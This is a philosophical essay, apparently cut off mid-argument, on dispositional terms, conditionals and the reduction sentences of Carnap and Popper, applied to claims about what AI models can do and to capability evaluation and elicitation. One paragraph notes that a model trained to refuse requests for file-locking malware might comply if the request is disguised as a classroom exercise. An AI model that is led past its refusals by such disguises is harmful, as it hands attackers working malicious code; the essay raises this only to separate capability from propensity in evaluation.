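# Dispositional terms, subjunctive conditionals and what it means to say an AI system can do something

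## What dispositional terms say

Dispositional terms, such as "soluble", "fragile", "flammable" and "poisonous", describe a thing by what it would do in certain circumstances. Philosophers have argued since the 1920s about how to define them. They are hard to define because such a term can be true of a thing that never does what the term describes.

Jansen's *On Ascribing Dispositions* uses a lump of sugar named Zucky as a standing example. Suppose Zucky sits on a shelf for a year and then falls into a fire, without ever touching water. It was still soluble the whole time it sat on the shelf. Hardly anyone would conclude that it wasn't, or that the question of whether it was had no answer.

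Suppose a developer runs a language model, a computer program that produces text in reply to text, for six months and then withdraws it. Users ask it for a good deal of mathematics, but nobody asks for a proof that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4. The model was quite possibly able to give one, since the proof is a standard undergraduate exercise, and the fact that nobody asked has no bearing on whether it could. "Able to prove it" may be true of the withdrawn model just as "soluble" was true of the burnt lump. One may feel less sure about the model, but only because less is known about it. People have dissolved enormous quantities of sugar, and Zucky was sugar, whereas language models do not all behave alike.

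### Disposition, stimulus condition, manifestation

Solubility is a *disposition*, a property that a thing can have without displaying it. Dissolving is its *manifestation*, the event that displays the disposition. Being put in water is its *stimulus condition*, the circumstance in which we expect the manifestation.

Solubility is an unusually simple case. Fragility is more complicated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out. A fragile thing may shatter, crack, splinter or, if it is a house of cards, collapse, and the cause may be a blow, a twist or a shake. The word "fragile" doesn't specify the response or the cause. Philosophers therefore often replace everyday words like this with longer phrases that specify both, such as "disposed to break in response to a blow". They call the short words conventional dispositions and the long phrases canonical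 ones.

In ordinary talk people leave out the circumstances and are usually understood. In Jansen's example, a walker who hears that a bridge is stable takes this to mean that it is stable under walkers, and perhaps cars. A lieutenant with a company of infantry needs to know whether the bridge will hold while the company marches across in step, because a rhythmic force can bring down a bridge that carries a much larger steady load. Both may use the word "stable", and each listener fills in the rest from shared assumptions about what the speaker has in mind. Claims about what an AI system "can do" leave out at least as much, and there are fewer shared assumptions to fill the gaps. "This model can write proofs" might mean that it can do so in one attempt, in the best of a hundred attempts, with the help of proof-checking software, or after specialists have spent a month working out how to ask.

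Other terms, such as "round", seem to report how a thing is at this moment. Philosophers call the properties they report *categorical*. A ball's roundness seems to depend only on its present shape, whatever happens to the ball later, while a glass's fragility has to do with what might happen to the glass. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, begins from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's remark that things are full of threats and promises. Goodman also found dispositions "ethereal" compared with size and shape, which is understandable, since two dishes could sit untouched in a cupboard for a century and still differ in that one of them is fragile. Philosophers have no agreed account of what categorical properties have in common, so for now the contrast is only a strong impression.

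### Two kinds of "if"

The natural way to explain "soluble" is to say that if the lump goes into water, it dissolves. Elementary logic offers an exact meaning for "if", the *material conditional*, written A ⊃ B. Its truth depends only on whether A is true and whether B is true.

| A: it goes into water | B: it dissolves | A ⊃ B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
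| false | false | true |

So A ⊃ B is false only when A is true and B is false, which makes it equivalent to "not-A, or B". There is a decent argument for the two bottom rows, though they look odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of a geometric figure that nobody has seen. "If it's a square, it has four sides" is true whether the figure turns out to be a square (the top row), some other rectangle or a triangle (the two bottom rows). If the truth of an "if" sentence depends only on the truth of its parts, then any "if" sentence in those rows has to be true. Gottlob Frege built this conditional into his new logic in 1879, and it works well in mathematics.

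For things that nobody tests it is hopeless. Put a dry pebble on the shelf next to the sugar, and suppose that neither ever gets wet. Both belong in the bottom row, so "if it goes into water, it dissolves" comes out true of the pebble as well as of the sugar. So does "if it goes into water, it turns to gold". (Rudolf Carnap's example was a wooden match that burns up before it ever touches water.)

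What the word "soluble" seems to need is a *subjunctive conditional*, a statement of what would happen if something were the case, whether or not it ever is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses a well-known pair of sentences to mark the difference:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anybody who knows that Kennedy died by an assassin's hand accepts the sentence with "did". Assume, as most historians do, that Oswald was the killer and acted alone. Then the sentence with "would have" is false, because without Oswald there would have been no killing. Yet its "if" part is false as well, and a material conditional with a false "if" part is always true. The truth of a "would" statement must therefore depend on something that the table leaves out. (The pair usually goes under the name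 of the philosopher Ernest Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* give Adams's own sentences of 1970 as a different pair, about whether Kennedy would be alive today.)

A simpler case helps show what is missing. Suppose someone warns you that you will get a shock if you touch a certain wire, so you don't touch it. Whether you would have got a shock depends on whether the wire was live, whether you were wearing rubber gloves, and so on.

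The "if" part of a subjunctive conditional can be true, even though these conditionals are also called *counterfactuals*. A doctor may say that if the patient had swallowed arsenic, they would have exactly the symptoms they now have, and may offer this as a reason to think that the patient did swallow arsenic. Similarly, "Zucky would dissolve if it went into water" still applies when somebody drops Zucky into a cup of tea. The statement is a tempting paraphrase of "soluble" because it covers both tested and untested lumps.

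### Meaning, test and evidence

The meaning of a dispositional term is different from the test people use for it and from the evidence that it applies. "Soluble" describes how a thing would behave in water. A test is a procedure, such as stirring five grams into a glass of water at room temperature for a minute. Evidence is anything that bears on the answer, and much of it is available without testing a particular lump of sugar, because other lumps have dissolved and chemists know what water does to sugar. People who object that nobody could know whether a "would" statement about an untested thing is true have a fair complaint, but they tend to confuse meaning, test and evidence. A test can also mislead, since a soluble lump will stay undissolved in water that is already saturated with sugar.

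Writers on AI do not always keep these apart. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a system's capability as what it can do "under a stated evaluation protocol", and so calls capability clearly observable, and measurable through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The definition is meant to avoid the term "intelligence", which has no agreed definition and carries assumptions over from biology. That aim is reasonable, but the definition makes the test part of the meaning of "capability". Strictly, an evaluator who rewords the questions and gets a better score has then measured a different capability. It also makes no sense to say that the earlier protocol missed something the model could do all along, which is a strange result because people who test models say this constantly.

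The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes a model's benchmark score from the ability it is meant to measure. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls what the evaluator wants to measure the "measurement construct", an abstract concept such as mathematical reasoning that nobody can measure directly. The evaluator picks a benchmark and has to argue that it measures the construct. The score can overstate or understate the model's ability. A model whose training data contained the questions may score higher than it would on fresh ones. A prompt that suits a model badly may lower its score, and the evaluator then learns little about what the model could do with a better prompt.

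If a disposition always manifests in the right circumstances, Jansen notes, three claims cannot all be true: the thing has the disposition, the thing is in the right circumstances, and the manifestation does not occur. Suppose two experimenters see the lump stay solid in the same glass. If one is certain that the circumstances were right, she will conclude that the lump is not soluble. If the other is certain that the lump is soluble, he will conclude that the circumstances were wrong and look for better ones. Experimenters in AI evaluation also differ in which of these two claims they give up when a test fails.

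### Language models and elicitation

Here, a language model is a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*, and a fixed procedure for turning text into more text. Training adjusts the weights. They stay fixed in ordinary use, but developers can change them by training a finished model further. A user supplies a *prompt*. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of the random draw, the same prompt can yield a sound proof on one run and a flawed one on the next. Developers usually add other software around the model, such as memory, a web browser or a means of running code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this software "scaffolding" and reserves "system" for the whole assembly. For example,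 GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built on several models. The *background conditions* of a test are whatever stays fixed around the model during the test, including the prompt format, the sampling method and the tools.

*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show what it can do. Evaluators reword the instructions, change the layout of a question, let the model reason for longer, supply tools, or allow many attempts and count the best. Some train the model a little more. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to adjust their method on one set of questions and report the score from another, since otherwise they may only have fitted the method to the quirks of particular questions. Its definition of elicitation speaks of "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities after training. Putting a lump of sugar in water does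 not make it soluble, but elicitation can change what a model is able to do, so evaluators cannot tell from a higher score alone whether they have unlocked an ability or enhanced it.

### "Can" and "would"

Abilities also differ from solubility in that a system can have an ability and still not exercise it when asked. A model trained to refuse requests for malicious software might decline a hundred times out of a hundred when asked for a program that locks the files on a stranger's computer. "It would write the program if someone asked" is then false, but "It can write the program" may well be true. A person who disguises the request as a classroom exercise might have working code within a minute. Evaluators therefore distinguish capability evaluations, which concern what a model can do, from propensity evaluations, which concern how likely it is to behave in a certain way. They also need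 to record whether a model's safeguards were on during a test, since refusals are poor evidence of inability.

Philosophers often use "ability" in a narrower sense than evaluators do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), an ability is a power that relates an agent to an action, so a glass has dispositions but no abilities. Whether a language model is an agent in that sense is contentious, and people who test models generally say "capability" instead. Here both words can mean a power to do something successfully and not by luck. "Can" is ambiguous even when applied to people, since a trained tennis player who is miles from any court can serve in one sense but not in another.

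Claims that AI cannot do something are harder to establish than claims that it can. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed several tasks that most experts judged general-purpose AI unable to perform, including solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. Newer models have since solved such problems. This does not show whether the February models could have solved them, because the newer models have different weights and evaluators had tested the older ones with only certain prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. If a system has not done something under any method anyone has tried, what follows about whether it can?

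## Carnap: why tests cannot define "soluble", and what he put in place of a definition

Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s and wanted to connect every term of science to observation. He first expected to do this with definitions, starting from words for what people can see and feel, using those to define further words, and continuing up to the abstract terms of physics. In *Two Constants in Carnap's View on Scientific Theories*, Lutz traces the end of this plan to disposition terms, which Carnap came to think could not be defined in this way.

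Carnap set out the argument in *Testability and Meaning* (1936). He mentions "visible", "smellable", "fragile" and "tearable", but his worked example is "soluble".

### The burnt match

Write Q1(x,t) for "x goes into water at time t", Q2(x,t) for "x dissolves at time t", and Q3(x) for "x is soluble in water". Anyone can watch a thing go into water or dissolve, so suppose that Q1 and Q2 are already clear and only Q3 needs a definition. The obvious proposal is that a thing is soluble if it dissolves whenever it goes into water:

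Q3(x) ≡ (t)[Q1(x,t) ⊃ Q2(x,t)]

Here ≡ means "if and only if", (t) means "for every time t", and ⊃ is the material conditional.

Now take a wooden match, c, that burned up yesterday without ever having touched water.

1. The match never goes into water, so Q1(c,t) is false at every time t.
2. A material conditional with a false "if" part is true, so Q1(c,t) ⊃ Q2(c,t) is true at every time t.
3. Therefore (t)[Q1(c,t) ⊃ Q2(c,t)] is true.
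4. By the definition, Q3(c) is true, which means that the match was soluble.

The definition counts the match as soluble, but wood does not dissolve in water, so the definition is wrong. It also counts everything else that is never put into water as soluble. Because the match is never put into water, it also satisfies a parallel definition of "insoluble" (whenever the thing is put into water, it does not dissolve), so it would be both soluble and insoluble.

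We could require an actual test, and define a soluble thing as one that at some time goes into water and dissolves. Under this definition the match is insoluble, as it should be, but so is Zucky, the lump of sugar that never touched water.

Carnap adds that no other definition will work either. He does not spell out why, but comparing Zucky with the match shows the problem. Neither ever goes into water, and neither ever dissolves. Any definition that mentions only going into water and dissolving, however it combines them with "and", "or" and "not", must therefore classify the two alike, even though Zucky was soluble and the match was not.

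The proposed definition also makes it impossible to prove by testing that a thing is soluble, even if the thing does get wet. The symbol (t) covers every time, past and future. Suppose someone lowers a block of salt into a tank each morning, watches some of it dissolve and lifts out the rest. After a hundred mornings she has a hundred instances of "if it goes into water at t, it dissolves at t", but she still cannot deduce that it will dissolve tomorrow. As Carnap points out, a universal sentence does not follow from any finite set of its instances. A single contrary instance does disprove it, so one failure to dissolve in water would prove that the block is not soluble.

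This bothered Carnap less than the match did. He had already given up the idea, which some of the Vienna Circle still held, that a statement is meaningful only if people can conclusively verify it. Even "there is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies an endless series of predictions about what further observations would show, and nobody can check them all. People stop checking when they are sure enough. So one is merely less than certain of the right answer about the block of salt, whereas the definition gives a definite but false answer about the match.

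### Tested things of the same kind

Nobody who calls the match insoluble is thinking of that match's history. They are thinking of other pieces of wood, plenty of which have gone into water and come out again. It is natural to try to build this into the definition. The Finnish philosopher Eino Kaila proposed something of the sort, Anders Wedberg quoted the proposal in 1944 in order to criticise it, and Thomas Storer published a variant in 1951. Pap (1978), in *Disposition Concepts and Extensional Logic*, a paper from the 1950s that appeared again in a later anthology, traces this history and discusses the idea, which one can put like this:

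x is soluble if and only if x belongs to some kind K such that at least one member of K has gone into water, and every member of K that goes into water dissolves.

Without the requirement that at least one member has gone into water, a kind whose members all stayed dry would qualify automatically, and the problem of the burnt match would return. With it, the definition seems to work. Zucky belongs to the kind *sugar*, and many members of that kind have gone into water and dissolved. The match belongs to the kind *wood*, which does not dissolve in water.

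But the definition requires only that there be *some* suitable kind, and so far nothing limits what may count as one. Let b be a lump of sugar that dissolved in somebody's tea, and let K be the kind whose only members are b and the match c. The match never goes into water, so b is the only member of K that does. At least one member of K has therefore gone into water, and every member that ever goes into water dissolves, so the match is soluble. The same argument makes anything that stays dry soluble. If we pair the match with a wet pebble instead, a parallel definition of "insoluble" makes the match insoluble too, so the new definition is as useless as the one it replaced.

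A defender could reasonably object that "being c or b" isn't a kind, because describing it requires naming particular objects, but a ban on names does not help much. The description "made of sugar, or wooden and dry for as long as it exists" names no object. The match fits it, a great deal of sugar has gone into water, and everything fitting the description that goes into water dissolves, because the wooden things never go in. If mentions of staying dry are banned too, other descriptions will work. Pap remarks that a property such as "being the highest mountain" can single out one object without naming it, so one could use "made of sugar, or the longest match anyone ever struck", provided that this match stayed dry.

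Counting only kinds defined without an "or" does not solve the problem. Suppose that, by chance, the only white cubes exactly 17 millimetres across that were ever put in water were lumps of sugar, which all dissolved. A marble cube of that size and colour, never put in water, would then count as soluble. To exclude it, one has to say that the sugar cubes did not dissolve *because* they were white and 17 millimetres across, or that it is no law of nature that such cubes dissolve, or that the marble cube would not have dissolved if it had been put in water. These are all reasonable replies, but they bring back the "would" that the definition was supposed to avoid.

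Pap thinks the fault lies in the logic. The material conditional is *extensional*, meaning that its truth depends only on the truth of its parts, and Pap argues that ordinary talk of conditions cannot work that way. A professor might tell a student that to pass the course the student must write a term paper or pass an examination, but that neither is necessary by itself. These statements are consistent, but they contradict each other if "q is necessary for p" is written as p ⊃ q. "The paper is not necessary" becomes the denial of "the student passes the course ⊃ the student writes the paper", which is true only if the student passes the course without writing the paper. Likewise, "the examination is not necessary" is true only if the student passes the course without passing the examination. Together, the two denials mean that the student passes the course having done neither, which contradicts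 the rule that the student must do one or the other. Pap refers with approval to Arthur Burks, who in the early 1950s had set out axioms for a separate, causal "if" and applied it to dispositions.

In 1951 Gustav Bergmann tried to keep the original definition by analysing "the match is not soluble" into two other sentences, "the match is wooden" and the law "no wooden object is soluble". Pap replies that the law must itself contain the word "soluble" for the conclusion to follow, so the analysis does not explain what the word means. It only gives good grounds for believing that the match was insoluble.

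In 1945 Kaila suggested another approach, treating "soluble" as neither true nor false of a thing that nobody puts in water. Pap notes that this agrees with Carnap's own earlier proposal.

### Reduction sentences

Carnap's proposal uses the same three terms as the failed definition and changes their order:

(x)(t)[Q1(x,t) ⊃ (Q3(x) ≡ Q2(x,t))]

If anything goes into water at any time, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves at that time. For the match, Q1(c,t) is still false at every time, so the conditional is still true. But because "soluble" is now inside the conditional, this holds whether Q3(c) is true or false. It therefore no longer follows that the match was soluble, nor does it follow that it was not.

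Carnap calls this a *reduction sentence*. It is a partial definition, which fixes when a term applies only for things that meet a test condition. In the general case he uses two sentences, a *reduction pair*:

Q1 ⊃ (Q2 ⊃ Q3)

Q4 ⊃ (Q5 ⊃ ¬Q3)

The sign ¬ means "not", and Carnap drops the x and t for brevity. Q1 is a test and Q2 a result that shows the property to be present. Q4 and Q5 are a test and a result that show it to be absent, and they may be unrelated to Q1 and Q2. Medical tests often work like this. A positive result on a quick swab may be enough to establish an infection, while a negative result means little and only a slow laboratory culture can rule the infection out. If a patient has a negative swab and no culture, the reduction pair does not determine whether she is infected, even though she has taken a test.

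When one test does both jobs, Q4 is the same as Q1, and Q5 is simply the absence of Q2. The pair then becomes Q1 ⊃ (Q2 ⊃ Q3) together with Q1 ⊃ (¬Q2 ⊃ ¬Q3), and one can combine them into a single *bilateral reduction sentence*:

Q1 ⊃ (Q3 ≡ Q2)

The sentence about solubility has this form. Carnap also requires that the test condition be possible, since otherwise no case would ever be decided. His examples of useless conditions are "heated and not heated", which is logically impossible, and illumination by light travelling at 400,000 kilometres a second, which is physically impossible.

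The difference from a definition is easiest to see side by side. Two definitions agree with the bilateral sentence about everything that goes into water, and Carnap considers both:

| | Goes into water and dissolves | Goes into water and stays solid | Never goes into water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition: Q3 ≡ (Q1 and Q2) | soluble | not soluble | not soluble |
| Definition: Q3 ≡ (not-Q1 or Q2) | soluble | not soluble | soluble |
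| Reduction sentence: Q1 ⊃ (Q3 ≡ Q2) | soluble | not soluble | undetermined |

Carnap argues that a chemist wants neither of the definitions, because she does not want to declare all dry things soluble or all of them insoluble. She wants to leave the question open until she learns more, and then to decide some of these cases one way and some the other. If she had adopted a definition, she would then have to replace it with one that contradicts it, whereas she could keep a reduction sentence and add to it.

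For "soluble", the chemist might add the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both not soluble. Other pieces of wood have stayed solid in water, so the reduction sentence implies that they are not soluble, and the new law then implies that the match was not soluble either. Kaila and Storer wanted to put the same appeal to kinds into a definition. It is much less problematic as an additional law, because the chemist specifies which sort of kind matters, namely chemical substance, and claims only to have settled some more cases. She does not claim that every statement about solubility can be translated into statements about kinds.

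Some cases remain unsettled. Suppose a laboratory makes a new compound and uses up all of it in an experiment that involves no water, and nobody ever makes any more. On Carnap's account, the compound was neither soluble nor insoluble, because the word does not yet have a meaning for it. Further laws could settle the matter, such as one connecting solubility with molecular structure. According to Carnap, chemists discover such laws by experimenting on things to which the word already applies. When they extend a law to other things, they are deciding how to use the word. So "the match was not soluble" rests partly on evidence about wood and partly on a convention, though I doubt that many chemists would recognise the convention.

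A definition of "bachelor" as "unmarried man" lets us replace the word wherever it occurs, but a reduction sentence does not let us eliminate "soluble". To translate "Zucky is soluble", we would need an equivalent statement about going into water and dissolving, and the reduction sentence supplies one only for things that go into water. Carnap admits that this is a disadvantage. It would vanish if everything met the test condition, or if scientists added enough reduction pairs to cover every case, and they could then switch to a definition. Until then, "soluble" is firmly connected to observation but not defined in observable terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* quotes Carnap's admission that he had earlier failed to distinguish connecting a term to observation from defining it in observable terms.

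### Several tests for one term

Most scientific terms have more than one test. Carnap's example is the strength of an electric current. A physicist can measure it by how much heat it produces in the wire, how far it turns a magnetic needle, how much silver it separates from a solution, or how much hydrogen it separates from water. Each method gives a reduction sentence.

According to Carnap, one bilateral reduction sentence by itself asserts no facts. It introduces a new word and lays down how to use it, and nobody can be mistaken about that. Two of them together are another matter. Let Q3 mean that the wire carries a current of a certain strength. Let Q1 be the needle test and Q2 a certain deflection of the needle, and let Q4 be the silver test and Q5 a certain quantity of silver per minute:

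Q1 ⊃ (Q3 ≡ Q2)

Q4 ⊃ (Q3 ≡ Q5)

Suppose a physicist carries out both tests on the same wire at once. Then Q3 is true if and only if Q2 is, and Q3 is true if and only if Q5 is. It follows that Q2 is true if and only if Q5 is:

(Q1 and Q4) ⊃ (Q2 ≡ Q5)

The word "current" no longer appears. The remaining claim is that the needle turns by a certain amount exactly when a certain amount of silver separates, which could easily have been false. Someone who thought they were only explaining a word in two ways has therefore committed themselves to a law of nature. Similarly, a reduction pair with two different tests implies that nothing will ever pass one and fail the other.

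This is how physicists want the word to work, since they think they are measuring one thing by four methods. But if the needle and the silver ever disagreed, physicists would have to give up one of the reduction sentences, and they could not decide which by logic alone. Nor could an evaluator decide by logic alone which of two conflicting ways of testing a language model to trust. Carl Hempel, another philosopher of the same movement, later made a similar argument about whole theories. Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, reports that Hempel had almost persuaded Carnap that nobody could separate the part of a theory that gives its terms their meaning from the part that states facts.

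Carnap's own sentence about solubility has factual content too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. His claim that a bilateral reduction sentence has no factual content holds when all three terms apply to the same thing at the same moment, but his term for "soluble", Q3(x), has no time variable. If a thing dissolves in water on Monday, it therefore counts as soluble at all times, and it must also dissolve if it is put in water on Tuesday. If it stays solid on Tuesday, it is both soluble and not soluble. The sentence thus implies that a thing behaves the same way every time it is put in water. That is roughly true of sugar, but a language model's answers to the same prompt vary from run to run, so anyone who introduced "able to prove it" by a reduction sentence with a single run as the test would soon have a contradiction.

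Writing Q3(x,t), "soluble at time t", avoids the contradiction but loses most of the benefit, because a test result then applies only to the time of the test. A lump of sugar that dissolves in tea this afternoon would have been neither soluble nor insoluble this morning. To infer that it was soluble this morning, one needs the further premise that sugar does not gain or lose its solubility in between. Pap, who also attaches times to dispositions, points out that such a premise is an empirical law. For some dispositions it would be false, since objects gain and lose electric charge, and elastic bands lose their elasticity with age.

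### Objections to reduction sentences

Karl Popper objected that the procedure is circular, because "water" is also a dispositional term. Others have objected to Carnap's goal.

Mumford and Anjum, in *Carnap and the Anglo-Austrian Conspiracy against Dispositions*, treat reduction sentences as the first serious modern attempt to reduce or eliminate dispositions. In their account, Carnap saw that science is full of dispositional vocabulary, but he could not accept real dispositional properties because they would involve an unobservable connection between distinct things. The four milligrams of the lost compound are a good case for Mumford and Anjum, since most people would say that the compound was either soluble or not, and that we never found out.

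Carnap has a partial answer. He kept the word "soluble", and his main result was that nobody could eliminate it. He distrusted questions about the nature of an object that were asked without specifying the rules of language being used. If asked whether the compound "really" had the property, he would have asked what rules we have, or want, for applying "soluble" to such a compound. That position is consistent, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the compound had its properties before anybody made rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap did not consider in *Testability and Meaning* (1936) defining dispositions by "would" conditionals, though by 1956 he had mentioned the possibility of defining them with the help of causal necessity.

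Lutz (2017), in *Carnap on empirical significance*, raises a different objection. Carnap wanted a criterion to separate the meaningful terms of science from those of metaphysics, and one candidate required a chain of reduction sentences leading from observable terms to the term in question. Lutz finds this criterion almost trivial. Suppose we stipulate that if somebody weighs a thing, it is "enchanted" if and only if it weighs more than a kilogram. This is a bilateral reduction sentence that nobody can refute, so "enchanted" meets the criterion, and its inventor can still make any claim about enchanted things that nobody weighs. The objection seems correct, but it applies to reduction sentences as a criterion of meaningfulness. They might still describe correctly how "soluble" works.

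Carnap said that scientists only ever need to add reduction sentences to the ones they have. In *Dispositions, Reduction Sentences and Causal Conditionals*, D'Alessio argues that they also have to correct existing ones, because a test can go wrong, and that the possible mistakes differ from word to word.

A thing that dissolves in water is certainly soluble, but one that stays solid may be soluble too, because the water may have been too cold or the pressure wrong. So the half of the reduction sentence that treats staying solid as proof of insolubility is false as it stands. A chemist can correct it by requiring warmer water, and may later have to correct it again.

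"Fragile" has the opposite problem. A thing that breaks is breakable, but no single breakage proves it fragile, because a fragile thing must break *easily*, and how little pressure that means depends on what sort of thing it is. But a thing that survives the highest pressure anyone has ever produced is not fragile.

Either result of a test for "magnetic" can be misleading. A piece of iron may fail to move towards a magnet because friction holds it in place, or it may move towards a non-magnetic object because the table slopes.

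D'Alessio considers a reply on Carnap's behalf, that physicists introduce a new concept when they learn about friction and change the test to "put a piece of iron nearby, where there is little friction". The old word "magnetic" meant whatever the old test detected. The object failed that test, so it was not magnetic in the old sense, but it is magnetic in the new one. On this view the physicists have not corrected anything, and there only seems to have been a mistake because one word is used for two concepts.

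D'Alessio finds no reason to believe in this change of meaning, apart from a wish to save reduction sentences. It would be odd if a more reliable test for magnetism changed what physicists were testing for. The reply also fits badly with Carnap's own case for leaving terms open, in which scientists who add a test keep the same concept and specify it more fully. If adding a test preserves the concept, it is hard to see why withdrawing one should change it. This rejoinder is convincing, because people who discover that the water was saturated with sugar say they were wrong about the lump, not that they have started to speak of a new property.

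### Pure disposition terms and theoretical terms

Carnap's later work allows for interference. In *The Methodological Character of Theoretical Concepts* (1956), he divided the terms he had once treated alike into two groups.

A *pure disposition term* gets its whole meaning from one regularity, that things with the disposition give a certain response, without exception, whenever they meet a certain stimulus condition. If a thing meets the condition and does not respond, it lacks the disposition. Carnap placed these terms in an extended observation language.

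A *theoretical term* may also have a test, but scientists who use the term accept the result only if nothing interfered. A failed test is then evidence, possibly strong but never decisive, that the property is absent.

The same test can be used with a pure disposition term or a theoretical term. Suppose a candidate with a high fever scores 90 on an intelligence test. If "bright" is a pure disposition term that means "scores over 130 when given this test", the candidate is not bright, regardless of the fever. A psychologist who uses "bright" as a theoretical term will discard the result and retest the candidate the next week. Defining an AI system's capability as what it can do under a stated evaluation protocol makes "capability" a pure disposition term. An evaluator who blames a low score on a badly worded prompt is using "capability" as a theoretical term.

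Carnap thought that most of the terms scientists care about belong in the theoretical group. One reason is that scientists throw results away when they find that something disturbed the experiment, and they regard this as good practice. Another is that terms such as "mass" or "wave function" have no simple stimulus and response. They get their meaning from a whole theory, together with what Carnap called correspondence rules, which connect parts of the theory to observable things. In one of his examples, if one body is observably heavier than another, then its mass is greater. Hempel (1988) describes such sentences as giving theoretical terms a partial interpretation, and not necessarily a full definition. Reduction sentences can serve as correspondence rules, but in Carnap's later view they are unusual ones. Some correspondence rules give only probabilities. If a theoretical state leads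 to an observable event with a probability of 0.8, the event will fail to occur one time in five even when the state is present and nothing has gone wrong, so no single observation could be decisive.

Carnap also still wanted to leave room for later discoveries, as he had in 1936. In a 1959 lecture he managed to define theoretical terms explicitly, using a device from the mathematician David Hilbert that picks out some member of a class without specifying which. "Temperature", for instance, would stand for some unspecified magnitude that fits the theory. Psillos explains that Carnap liked the device because it left so much open. It gave, in Carnap's words, "just so much specification as we can give, and not more", and a physicist could add new laws without changing the definition.

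A scientist who is allowed to blame interference could use it to explain away every failure, but a claim of interference can usually be checked. If friction held the iron in place, the iron should move on a smoother surface. If the fever lowered the score, the candidate should do better when well. There is little reason to believe a scientist who blames interference and then refuses to look for it, and if the failures continue after the suspected causes are gone, that is fairly good evidence that the property was never there.

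It is less clear what remains in the group of pure disposition terms. D'Alessio's example of cold water suggests that even "soluble" doesn't belong there. If a soluble thing must dissolve in any water whatever, then sugar is not soluble, because it stays solid in saturated water. We could instead write the temperature, the pressure and the amount of sugar already in the water into the stimulus condition. That would give us a useful technical term, like those chemists print in tables, and one test might well be decisive for it. But people called sugar soluble long before anyone had drawn up such a list, and they were prepared to explain away a lump's failure to dissolve, so the word as they use it belongs with the theoretical terms.

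## Popper: every general term is dispositional

Carnap's reduction sentence explains "soluble" using "goes into water" and "dissolves", which he took to be clear already. Karl Popper, a Viennese philosopher who argued with the Vienna Circle for decades but never belonged to it, thought these expressions were dispositional too. In his view every general word describes how things would behave, so there are no purely observational words with which to explain "soluble".

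### A glass of water

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959; first published in German in 1934) uses the sentence "Here is a glass of water" to argue against the idea that perceptual experience justifies the statements of science. The idea was attractive because it seemed to avoid both dogmatism, which accepts statements without justification, and an infinite regress, in which each statement is justified by another. If perception could justify statements, seeing the glass of water on the table would be enough, and no further statement would be needed.

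A person who says "Here is a glass of water" claims more than they have seen. If the liquid is water, it will freeze in a freezer, put out a match and dissolve sugar. If it catches fire, the speaker was wrong, however clearly they saw it. An experience happens once, whereas "glass" and "water" apply to any number of things because those things behave in regular ways. Popper concludes that nobody can verify the sentence by experience or construct the meaning of "glass" or "water" out of experiences.

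Nobody can refute the sentence with complete certainty either, because that requires accepting some other statement, such as "the liquid is burning", which goes beyond experience in the same way. Popper still sees a difference between refuting the sentence and verifying it. Once people accept that the liquid is burning, they can deduce that it is not water, but they can never deduce from passed tests that it is water, because "this is water" implies infinitely many further tests.

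Carnap admitted something similar in 1936 about the white sheet of paper on the table. He gave up certainty but still hoped to connect every scientific term to observable ones. Popper thought no terms were purely observable.

### "Dissolved", "broken" and "red"

In an appendix that he added to the English edition, Popper says that all universals (general terms, as opposed to names of individual things) are dispositional, including words like "glass" and "water". He considers "soluble" and "breakable" more dispositional than "dissolved" and "broken", but thinks that people overlook how much "dissolved" and "broken" also imply about behaviour.

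A chemist who says that sugar has dissolved in water, and not merely that it has disappeared, expects to get it back by evaporating the water. A strip of magnesium also disappears in hydrochloric acid, but evaporating the liquid leaves a white salt and no magnesium, so a careful chemist says that the magnesium reacted with the acid. The two disappearances may look alike, but they differ in what would remain if the liquid were evaporated.

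"Broken" works in a similar way. A doctor who is unsure whether a bone is broken checks whether it moves where it shouldn't. Even "red" is dispositional, because a red surface is one that reflects red light and so looks red in daylight. A white wall may look the same under a red lamp, but it won't in daylight. In general, Popper advises asking what tests we would carry out if we doubted that the word applied.

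By the same reasoning, an evaluator who records that a language model "solved" a problem claims more than she has observed. If she had doubts, she would run the proof through a proof checker or ask another mathematician to read it, and she would withdraw the word "solved" if a step turned out to be wrong.

Popper therefore rejects any sharp line between an observational language and a theoretical one. He suggests, not entirely seriously, that people regard the words they learned before a certain age as factual and the words they learned later as theoretical. In 1956 Carnap still placed pure disposition terms in an extended observation language, whereas Popper held that there was no observation language to extend.

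### The circle through "water"

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, uses the same idea against reduction sentences. The argument comes from "The Demarcation between Science and Metaphysics", an essay that he wrote in 1955 for Paul Schilpp's volume on Carnap. Most of the essay concerns Carnap's plan for a language of science that would exclude metaphysics, but one passage deals with "soluble":

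1. To reduce "soluble" is to connect it to words that are closer to observation.
2. Carnap's reduction sentence connects it to "water" and "dissolves".
3. These words are dispositional too, so they also need reducing.
4. One of the tests for water is that things which are soluble in water dissolve in it.
5. A reduction sentence for "water" that uses this test contains the word "soluble".
6. So we need "water" to introduce "soluble", and "soluble" to introduce "water".

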